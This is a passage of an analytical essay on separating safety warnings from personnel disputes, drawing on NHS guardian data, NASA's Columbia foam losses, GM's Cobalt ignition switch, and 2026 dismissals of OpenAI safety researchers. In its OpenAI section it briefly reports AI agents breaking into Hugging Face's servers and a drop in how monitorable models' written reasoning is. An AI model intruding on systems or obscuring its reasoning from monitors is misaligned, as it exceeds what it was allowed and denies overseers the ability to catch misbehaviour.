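The figures for patient safety, worker safety and bullying add up to 28,492, which is fewer than the number of cases, so they don't prove any overlap by themselves. Adding inappropriate attitudes brings the total to 44,094, which is 6,324 more than the number of cases, so some cases must have had more than one element. A case with all four adds three to that surplus, so at least 2,108 cases, nearly 6 percent, had more than one. The true figure is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that every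 overlapping case had all four.

The Office doesn't publish how often different types of concern were raised together, so the number of patient safety concerns that came with a complaint about bullying could be anything from zero to 6,507. Of the figures missing from the data, this one would be the most useful to anyone designing a system for mixed complaints.

The totals also depend on which categories guardians can choose from. In 2022/23, the first year with figures for inappropriate attitudes, the share of cases involving bullying fell from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. The new category probably accounts for at least part of that drop.

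The number of cases involving patient safety has almost tripled from 2,266 in 2017/18, though their share of all cases has fallen from 32 percent. This is mildly reassuring for people who might fear that personal complaints would crowd out safety concerns in such a system, but it doesn't establish that anyone acted on the concerns, and the scheme itself grew over the same period. The National Guardian's Office is now closing, and its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) says the Office's responsibilities are moving to healthcare providers, with oversight by the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator.

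### Cost, delay and contradictory findings

Separate handling needs two sets of people, and AI companies are short of people who can judge a test. The burden at the NRC has been small in one respect, because staff use the formal process about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. AI researchers may well argue about tests more often than that. A company could limit the number of formal cases as both agencies do, by expecting people to talk first. For example, a panel would be unnecessary if the manager restored the seven days that afternoon.

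However, the NRC's directive required no written record of informal talks, so a complaint might go undocumented if a manager talked the employee out of it. A two-line note of the employee's objection and how the manager resolved it would take almost no effort.

Delay is a stronger objection to the NRC's old timetable than to handling the two inquiries separately. Running them at the same time is normally faster than running one after the other. The exception is when both need the same witnesses, since a test team of five can't spend the week before a launch in interviews. The safety inquiry should then come first, because a personnel investigator can still ask about the manager's behaviour after the launch.

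Critics may also worry that the two inquiries will contradict each other, though many apparent contradictions aren't real. If the personnel office concludes that the manager behaved reasonably and the reviewers conclude that the test was too short, both can be right, because someone can behave reasonably and still make a bad decision. The inquiries contradict each other only if they reach different conclusions about a fact they both need, such as whether the manager knew what the short test left out. The handlers could avoid most such conflicts by agreeing on a single timeline and sharing the evidence for it, while keeping the rest of the personnel file private.

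The GPT-4 Turbo dispute depended on one such shared fact, what OpenAI's lawyers had said about the review. Anyone judging Altman's honesty needed to know it, and so did anyone deciding whether to hold the review. Sutskever feared that Altman would find out about his memo, which is a fair objection to opening a second inquiry. But someone could have asked a lawyer about the review, as Murati did, without mentioning the memo.

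### A safety claim used as a shield

An employee who expects to be dismissed has a reason to file a safety complaint first, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. Companies can discourage this without ignoring the complaint. The NRC directive required the panel to disregard the employee's motives, but allowed supervisors to start or continue an unrelated personnel action against someone who had filed an opinion. An employee who had committed misconduct would gain little by complaining, and the agency would still learn whether the complaint was true.

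Deciding what counts as unrelated is difficult, and AI companies have argued about it with employees they dismissed. A manager who opens a conduct case the day after receiving the researcher's email shouldn't decide whether the two are related. Someone outside the team could check whether the company had evidence of misconduct before the email arrived, and whether it had treated other people the same way for the same conduct. If the misconduct is how the researcher raised the concern, such as shouting in the meeting or copying test results to show a colleague, the two matters are related and the same person has to consider both.

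Separation can also go too far, as when a personnel investigator treats the manager's interruptions as bad manners and the safety reviewers never hear about them. If the manager regularly talks over people who report faults, the reviewers need to know, because other findings may have been lost in the same way. The personnel investigator should therefore ask what the researcher was saying when the manager interrupted.

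## Can insiders recognise a safety problem in time?

The narrow view works only if people inside an organization can tell a danger from a nuisance while there is still time to act. Splitting a mixed complaint takes the same skill, since someone has to notice which part is about danger. AI companies publish too little about their internal complaints for outsiders to judge how good their staff are at this. Investigators have documented how staff judged danger much better at NASA, which lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and at General Motors (GM), which took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. In both organizations, people had known about the fault for years and had classified it as something other than a safety problem.

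### How foam became a maintenance job

Pieces of the foam insulation on the space shuttle's external fuel tank broke off during launch. The original design rules forbade this because the shuttle needed its heat shield to survive re-entry, and parts of the shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles on the first flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace about 300. NASA kept flying, and over the life of the programme shuttles returned with an average of 143 divots in their tiles.

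When NASA managers declared a problem an "In-Flight Anomaly", staff had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it didn't threaten the shuttle or its crew. Managers declared anomalies for the large foam losses they noticed, but staff could close an anomaly by repairing the tiles, without finding out why the foam had come off. In 1990 managers began calling foam loss a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair to make between flights.

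| Date | What happened | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | Foam came off the bipod ramp, where the tank attaches to the shuttle | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| December 1988 | Debris from a booster knocked off a tile, and heat nearly burned through | Anomaly, closed after a change of booster material |
| June 1992 | Bipod foam came off, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage to date | "Accepted flight risk" in one office, not a "flight or safety issue" in another |
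| April 1993 | Debris damaged a large area of tiles | "In family", meaning within past experience |
| October 2002 | Bipod foam hit a booster | An "action", due after the next launch |
| January 2003 | Bipod foam hit *Columbia*'s wing | A turnaround issue |

The two offices reached contradictory verdicts in 1992. NASA defined an "accepted risk" as a known threat that managers had decided to tolerate, and "no safety-of-flight issue" as no threat to the crew or vehicle. The accident board found that managers had come to confuse the two.

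In October 2002, photo specialists recommended declaring an anomaly after a 12-inch chunk of bipod foam hit a shuttle's booster. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, and let its deadline slip until after the next two planned flights. They had declared an anomaly for every earlier loss of bipod foam they knew about. Declaring one this time could have delayed the next flight, which had to bring home a space station crew before they passed a 180-day limit. Headquarters was also determined to launch a new section of the station by 19 February 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The accident board concluded only that the schedule may have influenced the decision.

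Managers justified flying the shuttle again with a slide that wrongly stated, twice, that nobody had changed the ramp's design. They also cited 112 flights without serious damage from foam. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if foam had a one in a hundred chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, 112 safe flights in a row would happen about a third of the time.

NASA's rules required a discussion of unresolved anomalies before a launch, but not of unresolved actions. The review documents for *Columbia*'s last flight do not mention the October foam loss.

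### Three requests for pictures

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam hit *Columbia*'s left wing 82 seconds after launch. Photo analysts spotted the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Their chair, Bob Page, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale about getting military pictures of the wing in orbit. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, other managers agreed that the strike was not a safety issue and that the analysis could wait until after a holiday weekend, though engineers at Boeing worked through the weekend.

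The engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than any debris used to test the model. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles' full thickness, but the engineers discounted this because the model normally overestimated damage. For a better estimate, they needed to know exactly where the foam had hit.

On 21 January a contractor's manager phoned NASA with a second request for pictures. The same day Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, emailed a third request on behalf of the team studying the strike, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent the request to his own engineering managers rather than up the mission's chain of command, and shuttle managers later described it as an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

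Hale had meanwhile asked the Defense Department to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them knew of one. She did not ask the team studying the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

A contractor's manager then told the team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When accident investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The team wanted pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but had to show that it was dangerous to get them.

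Once managers regarded foam as a maintenance matter, the burden of proof was reversed. The anomaly rules required someone to show that a problem was safe before the next launch, but now engineers had to show that the foam was unsafe. The researcher with seven missing days of testing would face the same difficulty if the manager asked for evidence of a flaw before granting those days.

Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague. He never sent it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. NASA later created a dissent process with a separate line of technical authority, which would have given him a way to raise his concern outside that chain.

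On 24 January, a manager presented the team's findings at Ham's meeting. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but saw no safety issue so far. Ham asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only", and the manager said it would. The official minutes omit the exchange. Five days later, a senior NASA official accepted a new offer of military pictures, but only at low priority, because Ham's team had already decided that safety wasn't at stake. No pictures were taken. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

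Engineers as well as managers accepted that the foam strike was not a safety-of-flight issue. When a supervisor asked Rocha and several others on 27 January whether they agreed with that judgment, they all did, although most of the engineers still wanted pictures. The managers also knew of the danger. Ham had privately called the October case for flying "lousy". On 22 January she asked two colleagues whether foam was too light to do serious damage. One, Lambert Austin, told her it was not. The other passed the question to tile specialist Calvin Schomburg, who replied to him that a big enough piece could lead to a burn-through and the loss of the crew. Schomburg expected nothing that bad this time. They all knew that foam could destroy a shuttle, but they classified this strike as a repair job without looking at the wing.

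### A car that stalled

If a driver's knee brushed the key of a moving Chevrolet Cobalt, the ignition could slip out of the "run" position, stalling the engine and cutting the power steering and power brakes. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that this happened on a GM test track as early as 2004. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* adds that the programme's quality manager experienced a stall while driving and considered it a convenience issue. GM's engineers reasoned that a driver could still steer the car to the side of the road.

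According to the company's later inquiry, quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, GM staff treated the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, "something annoying but not particularly problematic". They did not realize that once the key had slipped, the airbags would not deploy if the stalled car hit a tree. Without that fact, their classification seems fairly reasonable, since cars stall for many reasons and most drivers manage to pull over.

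A company has to fix a safety defect, but it can ask whether fixing an inconvenience is worth the money. GM treated its ignition switch problem as an inconvenience, so its committees spent months on that question. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes how GM told dealers in February 2005 to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. GM did not tell the customers directly. The next month, engineers presented a committee with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

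GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, later told staff that investigators had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. Pro Rhetoric's *A Fundamental Failure* reproduces the speech. Her statement could be true even though employees argued about cost for months, because they didn't think safety was involved.

The engineers' classification also made the matter seem less urgent. The lawyer Anton Valukas, who led the inquiry, gave senators a short chronology in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014):

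- In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch, which was far below GM's own specification, authorized a better one without changing the part number.
- By 2007 GM staff had noticed that airbags were failing to deploy in Cobalt crashes. People outside the company had already connected this with the switch.
- By 2011 staff knew there was a pattern and that the switch might be the cause. The engineer told investigators that he had never changed it.
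- In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

Some of this delay had little to do with classification. The best clue was that later cars crashed differently, but the unchanged part number hid it, and the engineer's false answer added to the delay. But Valukas found no sense of urgency even as people died and the evidence against the switch grew.

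In 2014 GM admitted that the defect was linked to at least 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124. GM also paid a $35 million penalty for failing to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about the defect within five working days, the deadline for reporting a "safety-related defect" (NHTSA, 2014). As long as GM's staff believed the stalls were an inconvenience, they had no reason to think the five days had started.

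### Was the missing fact a good excuse?

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argued that engineers could have recognised the safety problem without knowing about the airbags. In the *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014), its director, Clarence Ditlow, called the inquiry "an elaborate whitewash". GM had lost a court case in the 1970s in which the judge held that a car that stalls in traffic is dangerous, and manufacturers had since carried out more than 300 safety recalls for stalling.

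Ditlow then wrote to Valukas with a more damaging example. According to the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a senior GM committee approved a safety recall in May 2004 for some sport utility vehicles because they could stall while moving. Engineers opened the file on the Cobalt's stalls that November and marked it as a non-safety issue. Valukas's report did not mention the recall.

GM put similar stalls in different categories within six months, which seriously weakens the missing fact as an excuse. The cases did differ, since the other vehicles might not restart and GM recalled them only after a long investigation by the regulator. The engineers working on the Cobalt may not have known about that recall. But the regulator's pressure seems to have affected the classification more than anything about the stall itself did.

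Ditlow's other claims are less convincing. He pointed out that Valukas did not examine about 2,000 reports GM had sent the regulator about deaths and injuries involving the recalled models. Those reports cover crashes of any cause, so they don't measure the harm from the switch. Ditlow also concluded that Valukas must have designed his report to protect GM from prosecution. Insurance Journal (2014) noted that Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. That is a good reason to check his report carefully, but its omissions don't establish a motive.

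### Why people keep the wrong account

The organizational theorist Karl Weick argued that people usually find out what they are dealing with by acting, and that their actions change the situation they are trying to understand. *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (Weick, 1988) applies this idea to the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. A control room operator who reacts to a strange reading changes the next reading, and soon can't separate the original fault from the effects of the response.

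Weick emphasised choices that are voluntary, public and hard to reverse. People look for reasons to justify such a choice, and the reasons gradually become assumptions that nobody checks. Bhopal's managers had announced that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a 1982 report. Because safety seemed to have been dealt with, they could later regard switching off the refrigeration on a tank of toxic chemicals as a fairly safe way to save electricity.

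NASA's managers made a similar commitment when they formally agreed in October 2002 that it was safe to fly with foam losses. Many of the same people handled *Columbia*'s flight three months later. Calling the new strike a safety issue would have contradicted their own decision.

Weick also argued that people notice the problems they think they can do something about. On 21 January Ham told her team that the foam didn't really matter during the flight, because "there is not much we can do about it". The accident board later worked out a rescue and repair scenario that might have saved the crew. Nobody at NASA did so during the flight, partly because they thought the crew was not in danger.

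Weick's central dilemma fits *Columbia* less well. In it, people can either take dangerous action that helps them understand the problem or do nothing and stay safe but confused. Turning the shuttle for a photograph would have interrupted some experiments, but it wasn't dangerous. Weick's *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster* (2010) puts more emphasis on how little people at Bhopal doubted their first ideas and how rarely they updated them, which is closer to what went wrong at NASA.

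Weick's best-known case is a 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana. TheorizeIt's *Theory of Organizational Sensemaking* lists his 1993 paper on it among the field's seminal works. A crew of firefighters parachuted in expecting a routine fire that they would control by the next morning. When the fire suddenly raced uphill towards them, their foreman lit a second fire in the grass ahead and told them to lie down in the ashes. The order made no sense to them, and they ran. Thirteen men died, while the foreman survived in the patch he had burned. Weick argued that the crew lost their understanding of the fire and their organization at the same time, and that each loss made the other worse. Once they no longer acted as a crew with a leader, they couldn't work out together what the foreman meant.

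*Columbia*'s engineers had days rather than minutes, and their organization stayed intact, but their roles were unclear. NASA's procedures required managers to set up a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a place in the chain of command, after a debris strike outside past experience. Managers never gave the debris team that status, so its members had a deadline but no manager responsible for their requests.

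The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed in a booster. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. In her study of the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had followed the rules, and that at each review they had accepted slightly more damage because the last flight had come back safely. She called this the normalization of deviance, and rejected the standard explanation that managers under pressure had knowingly broken the rules.

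The space shuttle's foam loss closely fits Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalization of deviance. It violated a written design requirement on every flight, and NASA's staff approved each exception through proper channels. The Chevrolet Cobalt case fits only in part. GM's engineers did get used to the stalls, but almost nobody knew that the ignition switch was below specification, so they could not have normalized that defect.

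*Columbia* is also a less independent test of the theory than it looks. The accident board cited Vaughan and interpreted the foam's history with *Challenger* in mind. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan credits analogy with moving her theory from sociology into public debate about the accident. Investigators who already know what pattern to expect are more likely to find it, although in this case they also found documents that supported it.

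Dunbar and Garud (2009), in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning*, thought the accident board had blamed individual managers too much. They argued that NASA judged its work by both crew safety and the schedule, so people interpreted the foam strike both as a possible threat to *Columbia* and as a possible delay to the next launch. Most of Ham's questions were about the delay. Dunbar and Garud concluded that the organization did nothing because the meaning of the strike stayed unsettled.

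The point about the two standards is right, and AI companies have them too. The manager who cut the test from ten days to three was thinking about a launch date, while the researcher was thinking about the safeguards. But Hale started trying to get pictures and Ham stopped it, so it isn't quite accurate that NASA did nothing. NASA as a whole may not have agreed on what the strike meant, but the people with authority had decided by the second day.

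### Inquiries already know the ending

Anyone who reads these cases now knows which warning was real, but the people involved did not know at the time. Dunbar and Garud quote the disaster researcher Barry Turner, who said that inquiries examine the problem as the disaster revealed it, which is different from the problem as people saw it beforehand. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage to the shuttle. Some were just conversations that nobody followed up, and nobody would have remembered them if the flight had been normal.

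Managers also had many other problems to consider. Dunbar and Garud put the number of documented shuttle hazards at 5,396. On 21 January, Ham's team discussed excess landing weight, a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and a communications fault before they discussed the foam. Six earlier flights had lost foam from the same place and landed safely, so an engineer who predicted disaster each time, including for Columbia, would have been wrong six times out of seven.

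Accident studies suffer from selection bias as well as hindsight, because nobody commissions an inquiry into a warning that came to nothing. Suppose that an organization's staff raise 1,000 worries a year, of which ten are real dangers, and that its managers are very good, correctly judging 90% of the real dangers and 90% of the false alarms. They will act on nine real dangers and 99 false alarms, so only about one in twelve of the worries they act on will be real. They will also dismiss 891 false alarms and one real danger. If that danger kills somebody, investigators will find an engineer who gave a warning and a manager who didn't listen, but they will hear very little about the 891 false alarms that managers were right to dismiss.

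The *Columbia* and Cobalt cases therefore can't show how often insiders misclassify a danger, or whether most organizations should take more warnings seriously. Every fact in both inquiries is consistent with the view that managers usually classify dangers correctly.

### Judging the decisions without the outcome

The cases can still support a more limited conclusion if the decisions look bad even to someone who doesn't know how the cases ended. If *Columbia* had landed safely, managers would still have decided that the strike was harmless before anyone analysed it. Ham would still have looked for the source of a request without asking the team that was studying the damage. These are faults in how people handled a question, and the evidence for them comes mostly from emails, logs and transcripts written before anyone knew the outcome.

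Both organizations also had a comparable case that didn't end in disaster. In December 1988, after debris hit the shuttle *Atlantis*, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. *Atlantis* landed safely, so an inspection can look sensible even without a fatal accident. *Columbia* had no robotic arm on its last flight, which made outside pictures more important. In GM's 2004 recall, managers classified a stall as a safety defect without knowing about the Cobalt's airbags.

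The engineers' request also makes sense when false alarms are common. If only one serious worry in twelve is real, grounding a fleet for each one would be very expensive, but taking a photograph would not. Rocha was asking NASA for images, not for an emergency declaration. An organization can reasonably require strong evidence before it cancels a launch and very little before it photographs a wing, but NASA's managers required strong evidence for both.

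Anyone who applied the narrow view strictly would have classified both faults as safety matters years earlier, because each broke an existing rule. NASA's requirements forbade shedding foam, and GM's switch failed GM's own specification. But everyone at NASA knew about the broken requirement and had stopped treating it as a requirement, and the GM engineer who knew about the switch's failure had approved it himself. A rule helps only if someone other than the people who have accepted the exceptions checks whether the organization is following it.

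The narrow view's other test, which requires a specific danger, does worse. Rocha could describe one, hot gas burning through the wing, but he couldn't show that it was likely without the pictures. GM's engineers couldn't describe the danger in their case. Such a threshold may be fair for deciding whom the law protects, but an organization that uses it to decide what to investigate will tend to miss dangers that only an investigation could reveal.

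### How far an AI model is like a shuttle

Like the organizations in these cases, AI companies have fixed launch dates, only a few specialists who can judge a danger, and managers who publicly committed themselves to the last release. Rosie Campbell objected to the early release of GPT-4 in India because it set a precedent, which is a worry about normalization of deviance, although she didn't use that term. A standard set of test questions can also be misapplied as Crater was, if staff keep using it for models far more capable than the ones it was written for.

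NASA had a numerical limit for how hard debris could hit a tile, and engineers could fire foam at a wing to see what happened. AI companies have fewer agreed limits, so it is harder to notice when they have drifted from one. GM had millions of cars on the road and a growing record of crashes, but the worst harms that AI researchers fear might come without a series of smaller ones first.

A company can test a model again at any time before release, which NASA could not do with a shuttle in orbit. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can also withdraw it within hours, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A mistake about a hosted model may therefore be easier to correct, if someone notices it.

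Weick's dilemma, in which the action that brings understanding can also do the harm, fits AI better than it fits *Columbia*. When companies release a model, they learn a great deal about how people misuse it, but only by exposing people to that misuse. They can learn some of the same things more safely from a longer test, which is a reason to be careful about cutting a test short.

A good safety record is also weaker evidence for an AI model than it was for the shuttle. Foam hit the shuttle at random, and each tank was much like the one before, so 112 safe flights were some evidence about the next. A new model may have abilities that the last one lacked, and the people attacking its safeguards learn from each other and keep trying. If the manager defends the three-day test by saying that the previous model passed a similar one and caused no trouble, the researcher can reply that this is a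 different model and attackers have had several more months to practise.

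## Dismissals that one side calls misconduct and the other retaliation

Some staff who warn of a danger lose their jobs soon afterwards. The employer usually cites misconduct, while the former employee says the company was punishing them for the warning. Both can be partly right, since someone can be correct about a danger and also have broken a rule.

A misconduct allegation is hardest to separate from a safety warning when the alleged misconduct is the way the employee passed the warning on. Judging the conduct then requires knowing what the employee was trying to report and whether the job allowed them to report it that way.

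### Three dismissals at OpenAI

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

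Korbak, Wang and Balesni had been pressing to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to give outsiders access, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). Much of this concerned "monitorability", meaning whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October, the three wrote that Korbak had helped look for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. They also wrote that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to prevent further losses, in discussion with board members and top executives. They do not mention filing a formal report under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, so these concerns probably reached the company's leaders as ordinary work.

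OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work required. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it cited "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

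OpenAI did not identify a document, a recipient or a date in any of these statements. Early press reports said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, relays a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. It would be reasonable for a company to protect such information, particularly if it was worried about theft.

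The three gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them.

| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | Which messages OpenAI objected to, and what it had authorized him to share |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared the company's intellectual property | What he shared, and whether his managers approved that material |
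| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | Whether OpenAI's logs agree, and whether it alleges anything else |

OpenAI's single public explanation covers three different allegations. By Wang's account, her case is about access to an inbox and involves no outside group. Someone who had the access logs and her request to the IT department could probably settle it quickly without needing an opinion on AI safety.

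The other two cases depend on what the job permitted. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials "before sharing them", so he evidently shared something. The two sides disagree about whether it was still sensitive and whether he had permission to share it. A personnel investigator could not answer the same questions about Korbak without finding out what METR needed to know for its audit.

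OpenAI's public account also differs from what Korbak says he heard. He wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the only reason for his dismissal and put nothing in writing. When OpenAI spoke to Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to METR. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was at least part of the complaint.

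Later reports described some of the evidence. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, though someone leaking secrets would also be expected to use them. Ilya Sutskever used disappearing email to send OpenAI's directors his memo about Sam Altman. The setting mostly makes the dispute harder to resolve, because OpenAI may be unable to recover what the researchers wrote, and the researchers may be unable to prove that it was harmless.

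OpenAI had let Redwood, an outside group, examine the Hugging Face incident alongside METR, but Nolan reports that this access lasted six days. Nobody has established publicly whether the chats with Greenblatt were part of that work, or whether OpenAI permitted them.

### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for an article in The Information about a supposedly less monitorable model design, and said the article had undermined their work. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They wrote that nobody at OpenAI had put that allegation to them, so they had never had a chance to answer it.

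They asked OpenAI to embed outside safety auditors in the company as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. The last request included clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. In an internal memo that the company gave NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The three also do not allege that OpenAI dismissed any of the 394 employees who had signed a petition for slower AI development, which was built around a term Wang coined. All this is some evidence that OpenAI did not object to the researchers' general views. But a company can easily say it agrees with a recommendation. Publishing rules on outside contacts would be more convincing,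 since those rules would also show what Korbak could have been expected to know.

OpenAI has respectable reasons for not publishing its evidence, since the files may contain the secrets it is trying to protect and a detailed public accusation could lead to a lawsuit. But those reasons don't explain why it would not give three former employees a written statement of what they had done.

### Questions from Congress

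Within days of the first report, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the dismissals "outrageous", wrote that "this looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand transparency. He could not have known then what information the researchers had shared, if any.

In his formal letter of 29 October, which 19 other House Democrats signed, he wrote slightly more cautiously of "apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin, they asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Their 11 sets of questions included what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November, but as members of the minority party they could not compel OpenAI to answer.

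The lawmakers also wrote, citing *The New York Times*, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin does not identify these employees, so the episode doesn't show that Korbak, Balesni or Wang gave the warning. But it suggests that raising a concern inside OpenAI did not always lead to a change.

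### The law on telling private outsiders

Whether the researchers legally count as whistleblowers depends heavily on whom they told. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, explained this shortly after the dismissals in a post that Nolan quotes. Existing law generally protects California whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not when they tell private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law protecting a disclosure to an outside AI safety organization.

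SB 53 follows the same pattern. California employers can also normally dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, so OpenAI would not need to prove that the material was secret. If Balesni sent a harmless document to a safety group and OpenAI wrongly believed it was confidential, the mistake alone would probably not make his dismissal unlawful.

Bullock added that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals, and that the lack of protection did not make them right. An unprotected conversation with an outsider also doesn't cancel the protection of an earlier report to a manager or a regulator. If such a report contributed to one of the three dismissals, OpenAI would still have to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway, though evidence of a real leak might be enough.

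Other laws differ on which outside disclosures they protect. American federal law can protect civil servants who talk to the press, as it did Teresa Chambers. In Britain, workers can sometimes tell almost anyone if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, aren't acting for personal gain and have chosen a reasonable recipient. They must normally have told their employer first or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. Australian law allows some disclosures to journalists and members of parliament, though not to AI safety groups, after the employee has told a regulator and waited at least 90 days.

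Bullock thinks disclosures to such groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, and there is a good case for this. A private group has no public duty to keep secrets and cannot make a company change anything. An employee may not recognize which detail would help a competitor or a thief. Anyone can start a safety organization, so legislators would also have to decide which ones qualify.

The usual argument for reporting to the government assumes that officials can understand the report. AI safety groups often have more of the relevant expertise, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the Hugging Face incident. Without a change in the law, a company could give staff access to a named independent organization, as requested in the Right to Warn letter, and have that organization sign a confidentiality agreement. This would protect both the company's secrets and the employee better than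 leaving each researcher to judge what is safe to say on Signal.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentions OpenAI's anonymous hotline, which is for reporting a problem to the company. Korbak would not have learned from it what he could discuss with METR.

### Why a lawful dismissal can still deter warnings

A dismissal can be lawful and justified and still discourage others from giving warnings. The remaining employees know that a colleague who worked closely with outside auditors lost his job and that a guard walked him out of the building, but they do not see the evidence behind the decision. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". Wang warned in a post that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next,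 without being told why".

The explanation matters more here than the dismissal. If OpenAI had told its staff what kind of document someone had sent and to what kind of recipient, they could have avoided doing the same and carried on with everything else. A vague reference to sensitive information gives a cautious person reason to avoid anything similar, including authorized conversations with auditors. This probably affects safety researchers more than most employees, because they handle sensitive material and need outside advice about it.

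The evidence that this happened at OpenAI is thin. It is mainly the three researchers' impressions of their former colleagues, and the researchers have an obvious interest in the conclusion. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of internal safety reports before and after the dismissals.

The best argument for OpenAI's position is that leaving real leaks unpunished would also harm safety. If executives believed that safety researchers passed confidential plans to outsiders, they would stop showing researchers the plans, and the researchers would learn about a risky model later than they do now. A company that wants its safety staff to see everything has to be able to enforce some rules about what they do with that information. The argument works only if the staff know the rules.

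### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in April 2024. By his account, he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and shared it with some board members after a security incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning over this, and later told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of warning him again.

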